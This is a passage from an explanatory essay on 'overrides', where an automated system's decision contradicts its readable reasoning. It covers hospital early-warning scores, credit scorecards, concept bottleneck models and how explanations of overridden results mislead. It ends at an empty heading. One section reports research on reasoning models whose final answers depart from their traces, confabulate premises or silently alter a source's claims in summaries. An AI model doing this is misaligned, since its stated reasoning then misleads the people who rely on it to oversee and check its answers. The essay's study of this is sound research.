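# When an AI System's Decision Contradicts the Reasoning It Shows

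## How a decision can go against the reasoning shown for it

Some automated decision systems show part of their reasoning along with the result. A lender's scorecard lists the points behind a credit score, a medical model may list the features it found in a scan, and a language model can write out its steps before it answers. A second model, a person or some other process can influence the result so that it contradicts the reasoning shown. The reader then has reasons that support a different decision from the one the system made.

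Acute hospitals in England, for example, use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which turns a patient's vital signs into points. A patient might breathe 22 times a minute, have an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen and a systolic blood pressure of 118, and be normal in pulse, temperature and alertness. The scoring chart in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* gives 2 points for the breathing rate, 1 for the saturation and none for the blood pressure, for a total of 3. Guidelines call for an urgent medical review at 5, so this patient counts as low risk.

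Now suppose the hospital also runs a machine-learning model that uses age and blood tests, which NEWS2 leaves out, and that the final alert combines the two. The model rates the patient as high risk, and the alert goes out as high risk. Beside the alert, the screen correctly lists the NEWS2 factors: a raised breathing rate and slightly low oxygen. But a nurse who takes these as the reasons for the alert will probably check the lungs first, even though a kidney test may have triggered it.

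A hospital could have good reasons to combine a readable score with an opaque one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART performed best. It is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is hard for a person to follow. The original NEWS, which staff can work out without a computer, beat two other AI scores.

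In this example the NEWS2 total is the *inspectable part*, the component of a system that a person can read and check. An *override* is a case *x* in which the final output, *d*(*x*), differs from the conclusion that the inspectable part supports, *r*(*x*). The *override rate* is the share of cases that are overrides. An *explanation* is the account of its output that a system gives to a person, here the list of factors. The blood tests reach the alert through a *side channel*, a path to the output that bypasses the inspectable part. A score supports a conclusion only once someone has set a threshold. If the threshold were 3 instead of 5, the same alert for the same patient would not be an override.

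### How scorecards and reasoning models work

A lender's scorecard adds up points for such things as length of employment, income and whether the applicant rents or owns a home, and the lender approves applicants whose total reaches the cut-off. Some banks have a person judge applications that score within a certain band, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank supervisor's examination manual whose text dates from March 2007. Lenders base the points on the records of past borrowers. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) sorts each characteristic into bins and gives every bin a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the bin's share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all defaulters. A bin that holds 30% of the good borrowers and 10% of the defaulters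 gets ln 3, or about 1.1. A logistic regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, a calculation that anyone with a table of the weights and coefficients can redo by hand.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought, before its final answer. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token from everything that came before. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the output into the trace, which it calls a draft, an optional explanation and an answer. In the trace, the model usually tries an approach, abandons it and tries another, a habit that developers strengthen with training that rewards correct answers. The answer doesn't have to match the trace's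 conclusion, because the model computes it from the question and the trace together. The model may follow the trace, reason further in the explanation, which Xiong and colleagues found it often does, or give an answer that the question alone had already made likely.

### Three forms of override

An opaque model can correct a readable baseline. The credit system that Kanziga and colleagues built starts from a scorecard's estimate *p* of the chance of default. A gradient-boosted model, which has learned from the scorecard's errors, predicts how far off the estimate is, and the system adds this correction *c* with a weight *α*:

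*p*(final) = *p* + *α* × *c*, held between 0 and 1.

The weight grows as *p* approaches one half, where the scorecard is least certain. If *p* is 0.35, the correction is 0.30 and the weight is 0.75, then the final figure is 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.575. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender rejects an applicant whom the scorecard alone would pass.

For each prediction, Kanziga and colleagues also compute an interpretability ratio, *p* / (*p* + |*α* × *c*|), which measures the scorecard's share in the result. Here it is 0.61, and they class anything below 0.7 as driven by machine learning. A lender who used this ratio to search for overrides would miss the narrow ones, because it depends on the size of the correction and not on whether the correction moves the result across the cut-off. For example, an applicant at 0.49 with a weighted correction of 0.02 ends at 0.51, on the other side of the cut-off,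 but the ratio is 0.96, which is in the band Kanziga and colleagues call fully interpretable.

A language model can reason toward one answer and give another. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, found an example from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The question included a software build file and asked which stage of the model's own development such a text would come from. In its reasoning, the model first leaned toward pretraining, then reconsidered and settled on evaluation, but it answered pretraining. Google releases only a summary of the model's trace, so the full trace may have returned to pretraining before the answer. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, describe a related pattern in models that summarise documents whose claims conflict with the models' beliefs. The models commit in the trace to reporting the source as written, then change the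 claim in the summary.

A person or a later stage of the process can also reverse a score. Lenders call this an override. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a high-side override as rejecting an applicant whom the automated system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one whom it would reject. The FDIC chapter explains that in both cases, the people who overrule the cut-off use information that the scoring system does not consider.

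Nurses do something similar. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 687 urgent medical reviews from six months of out-of-hours records for respiratory patients in Nottingham. In 101 of these reviews, the patient's NEWS2 score was below 5. A rising need for oxygen seems to have been one influence on staff, at both low and high scores. NEWS2 adds 2 points for any supplemental oxygen, so that part of the score doesn't change when the flow increases. Among patients on a given level of oxygen, those who had just moved up to it were between 1.8 and 3.4 times as likely to get a review as those who had been stable.

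### Consistency and faithfulness

A reasoning trace is *consistent* if the final answer follows from the stated reasoning, judged from the text alone. It is *faithful* if the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, which a reader cannot tell from the text alone. Santano points out that an auditor can check consistency in existing transcripts, while testing faithfulness requires an experiment that changes something and measures the effect.

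*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) combines consistency and causal influence in one measure. It checks whether the reasoning, explanation and answer all take the same position. It then inserts a flawed argument for a different position into the model's reasoning and checks whether the position of the new reasoning or the new answer shifts. A model passes on a question only if it is consistent both before and after the insertion and the inserted argument causes a shift. Consistency and causal influence can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

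The table below uses two invented examples and two from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Cox and colleagues altered the internal activations of small language models while the models were writing, to push them toward a chosen answer. Unusually, the experimenters knew what had produced the answer in these runs.

| | Faithful: the stated reasoning produced the answer | Unfaithful: something else produced the answer |
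|---|---|---|
| **Consistent: the answer follows** | A model solves an equation, gets *x* = 3 and answers 3. When an experimenter alters a step, the answer changes to match. | Under a push toward "yes", a model writes that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then judges a sentence about him plausible. |
| **Inconsistent: the answer does not follow** | A model reasons its way to one option, misreads the list and gives the letter of another. Had it reasoned to a different option, the letter would have changed too. | Under the same kind of push, a model states only true premises, which support "no", and answers "yes". |

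The Messi case is an example of *confabulation*, in which the model outputs false premises that make an already settled answer look supported. The case below it in the table is an example of *non-entailment*, in which the premises are true but the model's conclusion does not follow from them.

A reader with only the text can tell which row of this table a case belongs in, but not which column. An inconsistent trace shows that something has gone wrong, even if the cause is a slip. A consistent trace gives no such warning, but it may still be a rationalisation or leave out the part that matters. Zahraei and colleagues found that when GPT-4o altered a document's claim in a summary, its trace most typically covered structure and style and never addressed whether the claim was true.

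Reading a trace closely does not reliably show which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar steps about a possible error in the model's work. The first left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the performance the measurements would have allowed.

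### Cases that resemble an override

A wrong answer is an override only if it contradicts the reasoning shown for it. The grading instructions in *SAIL-RL* (2025) count an answer of 3 as consistent with a trace that reaches 1 + 1 = 3, because the answer matches the faulty reasoning. An override can also be correct. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and in the next step gives *x* = 73, the correct answer. Xiong and colleagues likewise allow that departing from the draft may improve accuracy, for instance when correct intermediate results precede a wrong conclusion. A high override rate therefore does not by itself mean that a system performs badly.

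A model that changes its mind in writing has not overridden its reasoning either. Under the grading rules of *AbductionBench* (2026), a model that contradicts itself and then acknowledges or corrects the contradiction has backtracked, and the grader does not mark this as a fault. In an override, the answer contradicts a conclusion that the model never withdrew. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a derivation that obtains *x* = 3, confirms it by substitution, and then states 5 as the final answer. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call this kind of mismatch an "unfaithful conclusion", though the text shows only that the answer is inconsistent with the reasoning. Some inconsistent transcripts also contain no override. Santano includes traces that only restate the question or are too thin to have led to the answer, and these support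 no conclusion that the answer could contradict.

The hardest case to classify is a clinician dismissing an alert. In the Nottingham records, 8,971 sets of observations scored 5 or more, and only 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent review. Hospitals may let senior nurses stand down a high score, for instance because a treatment plan is already in place. The score and the alert still agree in such a case, but the nurse decides not to act on them. This counts as an override only if the final output is taken to be the decision to call a doctor rather than the alert. Without dismissals, the 101 reviews at low scores give an override rate of about 0.3% of the 35,991 observation sets that Gonem and colleagues analysed. Counting dismissals raises the rate to about 24%. Anyone publishing an override rate therefore needs to state which output it refers to.

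Two questions remain for any system with overrides. The first is when an explanation taken from the overruled part misleads, which depends on what the display claims to explain and what its reader will infer. The second is whether an override should trigger *human review*, in which a person with the power to change the decision examines it. For the patient with a score of 3, the first answer determines what the screen should list beside the alert, and the second determines whether someone should look at the case because the score and the alert disagree.

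## When an explanation from the overruled part misleads

The list of factors beside the alert for the patient with a NEWS2 score of 3 is accurate under the heading "NEWS2 score", but wrong under the heading "Why this alert fired" if a kidney test triggered the alert. If the list has no heading, a busy nurse will probably assume it explains why the alert fired.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a readable baseline model to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and an opaque model to correct the estimate. Both work in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and negative values to less than 50%. On this scale, a model can add up the contributions of separate factors. The sum below starts from zero for simplicity, but a real model would start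 from the rate of deterioration among all its patients. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Contribution | Log-odds | Running total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Normal lactate | −0.9 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Age | +0.4 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Opaque correction | +2.5 | +1.0 | 73% |

The system sends an alert when the risk is above 50%. The baseline alone gives 18%, which is too low to trigger an alert, so the alert for this patient is an override.

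Now suppose the screen explains the alert by citing the one baseline factor that raised the risk, the patient's age. This is true of the baseline, where age adds 0.4. But without age the total would be +0.6, or 65%, and the alert would still fire. Without the correction the risk would be 18%, and it would not. (This assumes that the opaque model doesn't use age itself. If it does, removing age would change the correction too, and nobody could read the effect off the table.)

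The example suggests three tests for an explanation of an override:

- **Basis.** Does the explanation name what the decision rested on? "Age" fails, because the alert would have fired without it.
- **Disclosure.** Does it disclose that the part shown pointed the other way? "Age" gives no hint that the baseline put the risk at 18%.
- **Prediction.** Does it let the reader predict what would change the outcome? A doctor who takes age as the reason would expect no alert for a somewhat younger patient with the same results. In fact the contribution from age would have to fall from +0.4 to −0.6 before the alert stopped.

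The explanation "A second model triggered this alert" passes the basis test but fails another, because it doesn't tell the reader that the baseline pointed the other way. The basis test can give the wrong result when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. If another opaque model had also added +2.5, removing either correction alone would leave the alert in place, and someone checking the factors one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

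### Four ways to report the alert

The hospital could list only the baseline's factors: blood pressure, lactate and age. A doctor may notice that normal blood pressure is an odd reason for an alert. If the screen also shows each factor's contribution, the doctor can add them up, get −1.5 and see that the baseline's result contradicts the alert. Even then, the list doesn't include what caused the alert.

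A designer who finds those reassuring factors confusing might drop them and show only the factors that agree with the output. That would leave only age and remove the one clue that something else affected the output. It may also make the alert more persuasive than it should be. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from a language model. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. The experimenters picked the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

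Participants still treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation. On cars where the verdicts agreed, people who could see the agreement followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. But they rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. If a screen filters out every factor that points against the overall advice, its reader will always see agreement, even when there was none. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more, and in an exploratory analysis much of the increase came from trials where the prediction was wrong.

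A third option is to show the evidence on both sides. The opaque correction (+2.5) and age (+0.4) count for the alert, and normal blood pressure (−1.0) and normal lactate (−0.9) count against it. The list has to include the correction, because if the hospital listed only the baseline's factors, the doctor would see 0.4 in favour of the alert and 1.9 against it, even though it had fired.

Finally, the hospital could admit that it has no readable reason: "The standard score gives 18%, below the alert threshold. A second model raised this to 73%. We cannot say which findings caused the increase." This still directs attention to the right place, because a doctor who knows that the second model reads blood tests can at least start with those. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse…*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica notes that people can't say how they recognise a handwritten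 2, but may still be able to point to the mental process they think is responsible. She suggests that this could be useful, since the first step in debugging is to work out where to look.

| What the screen shows | Names the basis | Discloses the disagreement | Allows prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline factors only | No | Only if it gives their direction | No |
| Agreeing factors only | No | No | No |
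| Evidence for and against, including the correction | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Admission that there is no readable reason | Yes, but only the component | Yes | Partly |

The last two rows are marked "partly" because the reader can tell that the alert depends on the correction but can't tell which change in the patient would make the correction smaller.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a display will change what people do. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants that the two verdicts disagreed, their decisions barely changed. They rejected 46.7% of wrong advice, against 46.2% when the disagreement was hidden. This didn't hurt their accuracy, because disagreement didn't predict errors any better than agreement did. They also received no feedback that could teach them what disagreement meant. So the result doesn't show that people would ignore a disagreement that did predict errors.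 It does suggest that just telling people the two parts disagree doesn't help much, and Mishra and colleagues propose adding information about reliability. For the hospital, this could be the share of patients who deteriorated among past cases where the correction reversed the baseline.

### Why an override can be well founded

An alert can be right even when the report explaining it is misleading. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a classic case of a justified override. An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Even if the equation is excellent, any sensible person would override it, because it has no term for broken legs. Researchers who defend side channels in partly readable models rely on much the same point.

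Good reasoning can also include evidence against its conclusion. A doctor who says "her blood pressure and lactate are normal, but her kidney results worry me more" has acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained what outweighs it. The alert in the example could rest on this same judgment, but the screen misleads by showing "age" as the explanation.

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways in which new information can defeat an argument. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. If Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that some are not, his report is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think that the conclusion is false. If a reliable friend, Simon, warns that Herbert is incompetent, his warning is an *undercutting defeater*, which breaks the link between a reason (Herbert's report)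 and the conclusion drawn from it. The warning gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by accident. Defeat can also be partial. The philosopher Matthew McGrath counts as defeat anything that reduces the support a justification provides, even if some support remains.

An opaque correction could either rebut the baseline's conclusion or undercut the reasoning for it. If the baseline concludes that a patient is at low risk because their blood pressure reading is 120, a blood test that indicates kidney failure would rebut that conclusion. Finding out that the cuff is faulty and shows about 120 for everyone would undercut the reasoning. The cuff did show 120, and the patient may be fine, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so.

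The difference affects whether "age" is a misleading explanation. Suppose the opaque model has found only that the blood pressure and lactate readings are worthless. The right correction is then +1.9, which cancels those readings and leaves age alone at +0.4, or 60%, so the alert fires. Without age, the total would be 0, or exactly 50%, and the alert would not fire. Because the alert depends on age, citing it passes the basis test, although the screen should also mention the worthless readings.

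In the original example, the correction is +2.5. At most 1.9 of that can come from cancelling the reassuring readings, so at least 0.6 must come from something else, such as new evidence of illness. The number doesn't show how the correction divides between the two. A doctor would want to know, because faulty readings should be taken again, while new evidence of illness means someone should look for the illness.

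Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutter has force only in combination with a belief about what the targeted belief is based on. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. Whoever is right, a doctor needs to know what an alert is based on to discount it properly. Suppose an alert is based on this morning's kidney results, and the laboratory warns that those results are unreliable. A doctor who thinks the alert is based on the patient's age has no reason to connect the warning to the alert, and will keep trusting it after it has lost its support.

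Meehl's example is convincing partly because anyone can see why a broken leg matters. When a correction is opaque, the staff have to trust that there is a comparable reason for it somewhere in the data. That trust rests mainly on the record of how such corrections have turned out, which is another reason to show that record on the screen.

### Showing evidence for and against

The two-sided display has a well-developed theory behind it. The statistician I. J. Good popularised a measure called the *weight of evidence*, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. For a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*, it is

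weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*) ],

the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive value is evidence for the hypothesis and a negative value is evidence against it. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, its weight in favour of flu is log 2, or about 0.7. A credit scorecard's weights of evidence are the same measure.

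Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before the evidence + weight of evidence.

The weights of several pieces of evidence add up if each is calculated given the ones before it, so the order can affect how much weight each piece gets. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, whichever is counted first might get +2.0 and the other +0.1.

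The method suits overrides because it automatically shows contrary evidence as negative weights. It might also make the opaque correction more readable. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose training a separate model on the opaque model's predictions to estimate how probable each input is under each prediction, then calculating the weights from those estimates. The hospital could then perhaps report that most of the +2.5 came from a kidney test. However, their accuracy check favoured the method, because the model being explained and the estimating model made the same simplifying assumption about the data. A hospital whose opaque model works differently could get less accurate weights.

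Such a display can hide the disagreement when it shortens a long list. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to be parsimonious, and suggest that a tool with many items to show could include only those above some threshold. They cite Good's rule of thumb of 2, in either direction. In the worked example, this would leave only the correction, at +2.5. Normal blood pressure and normal lactate total −1.9, so they would fall short of the threshold even as a group. The doctor would see one large item in favour of the alert and no sign of disagreement. A designer could avoid this by showing the baseline's total, however small, whenever it falls on the other side of the alert threshold.

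Readers also need some training. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then watched them use the tool. Most could use it to answer questions, but seven had struggled during the tutorial with the idea of a prior probability, meaning the probability before seeing the evidence. Two later gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative input value. Ward staff would probably find the tool harder to use than these practitioners did.

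Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change called *evaluative AI*, in which a tool narrows down the options without choosing one. Miller compares two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always announces the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, because it typically gives no evidence against its recommendation or for the alternatives. In Miller's example of a skin lesion, an evaluative tool cuts seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor examine each. The evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, is the lesion's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and occasional bleeding. The evidence against it is the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of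 colour. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool for skin images that combines this approach with weights of evidence.

The proposal rests partly on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Miller reports that trainees who fixed on a first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who settled on a diagnosis quickly and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach takes more mental effort, so it suits infrequent decisions with serious consequences better than decisions made in bulk.

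Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this idea in an experiment. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but the groups differed in how much evidence they required before saying yes. On a standard scale, this threshold was 1.16 for people with no help. It was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, which could be chance. People given only the evidence also took longer, about 49 seconds per decision compared with 29 for those given a bare recommendation.

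One group in the experiment, whose situation was close to the hospital's, received a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Their threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone. Because an alert is already a recommendation, adding a column of contrary evidence makes the report more accurate but may not restore the judgment the doctor would have made without the alert. The evidence is limited, since the task was a word puzzle with lay participants, and a lower threshold did not make them less accurate.

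### The objection that every explanation is partial

A defender of the short list could reply that every explanation leaves things out. Even Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider parsimony a virtue, and a doctor who had to read every input to a model would have no time for the patient. If leaving something out were enough to mislead, every explanation would be misleading, and calling one misleading would be meaningless.

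The premise is correct, so a list that drops a factor worth 0.05 has not misled anyone. But when the remaining factor, "age", appears beside an alert as its explanation, the reader will infer that the alert fired because of the patient's age, which is false.

American securities law draws a similar line. In the 2024 Macquarie case, the US Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions, where a company discloses nothing on a subject, from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information. The rule in that case covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Mondaq (2024), a legal news site, quotes Justice Sotomayor's comparison between a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert. An alert with no explanation is like a pure omission. It's unhelpful, but a nurse who sees it knows that she hasn't been given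 a reason. An alert labelled "age" is like a half-truth, because it gives her a reason but leaves out critical information.

The defender has a fair point about context. If every nurse on the ward knows that the panel lists only baseline factors, nobody will be misled into thinking those factors caused the alert. But then the panel doesn't explain the alert, and the ward still lacks an explanation. Everyone who reads the screen also has to know the convention, including an agency nurse on her first shift.

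Whoever provides a partial explanation may also choose what to leave out. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations of the form "if this had been different, the decision would have changed". In their example, a lender turns Alice down and tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said he preferred explanations that change as few things as possible, which favours the second explanation, but he gave her the first to hide the role of gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another ranks higher under the provider's own criterion. Both of the lender's explanations are partial, but the one he gave Alice is cherry-picked because the other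 changes fewer things.

This definition gives the objection a precise answer, but it depends on the provider choosing the criterion in advance. Hinns and colleagues show how easily someone can choose it afterwards. In a second loan example with five possible explanations, counting changes ranks one that involves gender first. If the lender instead measures distance, after rescaling income and age, the top explanation is one that doesn't involve gender, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Either measure would look reasonable to an outsider. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can struggle to detect this kind of selection, and they recommend fixed, reproducible procedures rather than checks afterwards.

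Before seeing any cases, a provider could adopt the rule that an explanation of an override must include any factor whose absence would have changed the decision. US lending rules have a similar requirement, since a lender that combines a score with human judgment must take its reasons from the component the applicant failed. In the worked example, the provider's rule selects the correction and excludes age, whereas choosing factors because they are readable or because they agree with the output would select age every time.

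## Experiments on models with a readable part and an opaque bypass

In the hospital example, the baseline and the correction were separate numbers, so anyone could see when the correction had reversed the baseline. A neural network usually mixes its readable and opaque parts, so finding its overrides takes an experiment. Most of these experiments have used *concept bottleneck models*, image classifiers that score a picture for a list of named features before labeling it.

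### How a concept bottleneck model works

The model works in two stages. First, a neural network scores an image from 0 to 1 on each *concept*, a named feature such as "whiskers" or "tail". A second component, often a single linear layer, then weights and adds the scores to reach a label such as "cat". Developers train both stages on images annotated with the correct concepts and the correct label.

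The label depends only on the concept scores, so a user can trace it back to them, or correct a concept and let the second stage recompute the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

The design loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts for broad categories such as "clothes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, and no concept separates them, so a model that uses only the concepts has to guess among the three. Even a classifier given the true concepts for every picture got only 60% right.

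A side channel restores the accuracy. Here it consists of extra numbers, with no assigned names or meanings, that the network computes from the image and passes to the second stage along with the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in photographs of animals and birds. The table gives the accuracy of models restricted to their concepts, models with a side channel, and ordinary neural networks that use no concepts.

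| Task | Concepts available | Concepts only | With a side channel | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 8 | 57.1% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Clothing | 11 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Animals | 9 | 68.2% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Animals | 85 | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Birds | 22 | 47.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| Birds | 112 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 68.6% |

With a full list of concepts, the side channel adds at most about two points, so most of the loss comes from missing concepts, not from the two-stage design.

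Even without a side channel, information beyond the named concepts can affect the label. On the clothing task with eight concepts, an ordinary concept bottleneck model with no side channel reached 91.2% accuracy, although the true concepts allow only 60%. The extra information must have travelled inside the scores, an effect called *leakage*. For instance, the network could score T-shirts 0.83 for "top" and pullovers 0.91, and the second stage could learn to tell them apart by that difference. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model's accuracy fell to the 60% level. One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage uses it.

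The simplest hybrid model that could allow an override adds one opaque number to a readable score computed from the concepts, as the hospital's system did with its correction.

The formula for this hybrid is easy to read, but one of the two terms it adds is not. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) therefore separates *functional* interpretability, which concerns the formula, from *representation* interpretability, which concerns its inputs. The paper describes an extreme case in which a linear layer relies entirely on one unnamed input that already encodes the label, so the calculation is easy to follow but doesn't explain the answer.

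### Counting the overrides

Debot and Marra compare two ways of running the same model. In *default mode* the side channel works normally. If *x* is the image, *c* the concepts, *z* the side channel's value and *y* the label, the model computes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *c*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all possible values of *c* and *z*. In *bottleneck mode* they replace *p*(*z* | *x*) with a distribution *p*(*z*) that is the same for every image. The side channel then carries no information about the case, and only the concepts can distinguish one image from another.

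Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of cases in which the two modes give the same answer. If *r*(*x*), the conclusion that the inspectable part supports, is defined as the answer in bottleneck mode, then the override rate is one minus the score. A model that scores 60% has overrides in 40% of cases.

Defined this way, *r*(*x*) can differ from what a person would conclude from the concepts. In some of their models, bottleneck mode sets the side channel to its average over the training images. Suppose an additive hybrid has a concept score of −0.3, an average side-channel value of +0.5 and a side-channel value of +0.6 for this image. The default total is +0.3 and the bottleneck total is +0.2, so the modes agree and this case doesn't count as an override. But someone who saw only the concept score would expect a no, while the model answers yes in both modes.

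The score comes from a sample of test cases, so it has a margin of error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which for *n* independent cases limits the probability that the measured score is off by *ε* or more:

*P*(error ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 × exp(−2*nε*²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. With 1,000 cases this gives

*ε* = √[ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 1000)] = √(3.689 / 2000) ≈ 0.043.

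A measured score of 60% therefore has an interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62%, but a margin of two points would require about 4,600 test cases. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, which a hospital or lender can't take for granted.

The experiments tested five model designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether annotators had labelled each face male, young or attractive. The concepts were other attributes, such as blond hair, which don't fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts were the digits themselves, which are all the information the task requires.

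Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, even on the addition task with designs that could compute the sum from the concepts alone. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this because it rewards a correct answer equally whether the information passes through the concepts or the bypass.

Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. The training objective became, for each example,

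log-likelihood of the label + *α* × log-likelihood of the concepts − *β* × divergence between the modes,

where a larger *β* puts more weight on agreement. The penalty raised the independence scores substantially, and on the addition task the more flexible designs reached high accuracy without relying on the side channel. On CelebA, the best linear model scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. In the formula for "young", many of the heaviest weights had belonged to unnamed side-channel inputs. With the penalty, large weights went to concepts such as grey hair.

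A drop of 0.19 points is small, but it was measured on only one pair of models, and the two may make mistakes on different faces. The penalty may create agreement by weakening the side channel or by changing the readable part until it gives the same answers. Someone who wants to trust the readable part should therefore check its new weights as well as the agreement score.

### When the concepts suffice but the formula does not

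The linear models failed on the addition task for a different reason. They were accurate only when they depended on the side channel, and those that didn't depend on it were very inaccurate, even though the two digits determine the sum.

These models give each possible sum its own yes-or-no score. A linear formula can't correctly identify every pair of digits that sums to 5. It would add points for the first digit to points for the second and answer yes if the total passed a threshold. The total would have to pass for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, but not for 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. This is impossible because the two yes cases use the same four point values as the two no cases (2 and 3 in first place, 2 and 3 in second place), so their combined totals are equal.

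The same difficulty arises with the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Debot and Marra show how a side channel overcomes it. One unnamed input can encode "the first but not the second" and another "the second but not the first", so the linear layer only has to check whether either is present. The side channel has combined the concepts in a way that the readable formula could not, without adding new facts about the image.

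A developer therefore can't tell from an override rate whether a model has too few concepts or too simple a formula. The developer can collect more concepts in the first case and allow a richer formula in the second. Debot and Marra tried a richer formula with a design that applies logical rules to the concepts. The rules it learned didn't help on the addition task, but when the researchers used rules from decision trees instead, it reached near-perfect accuracy and independence.

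### Measures that can miss an override

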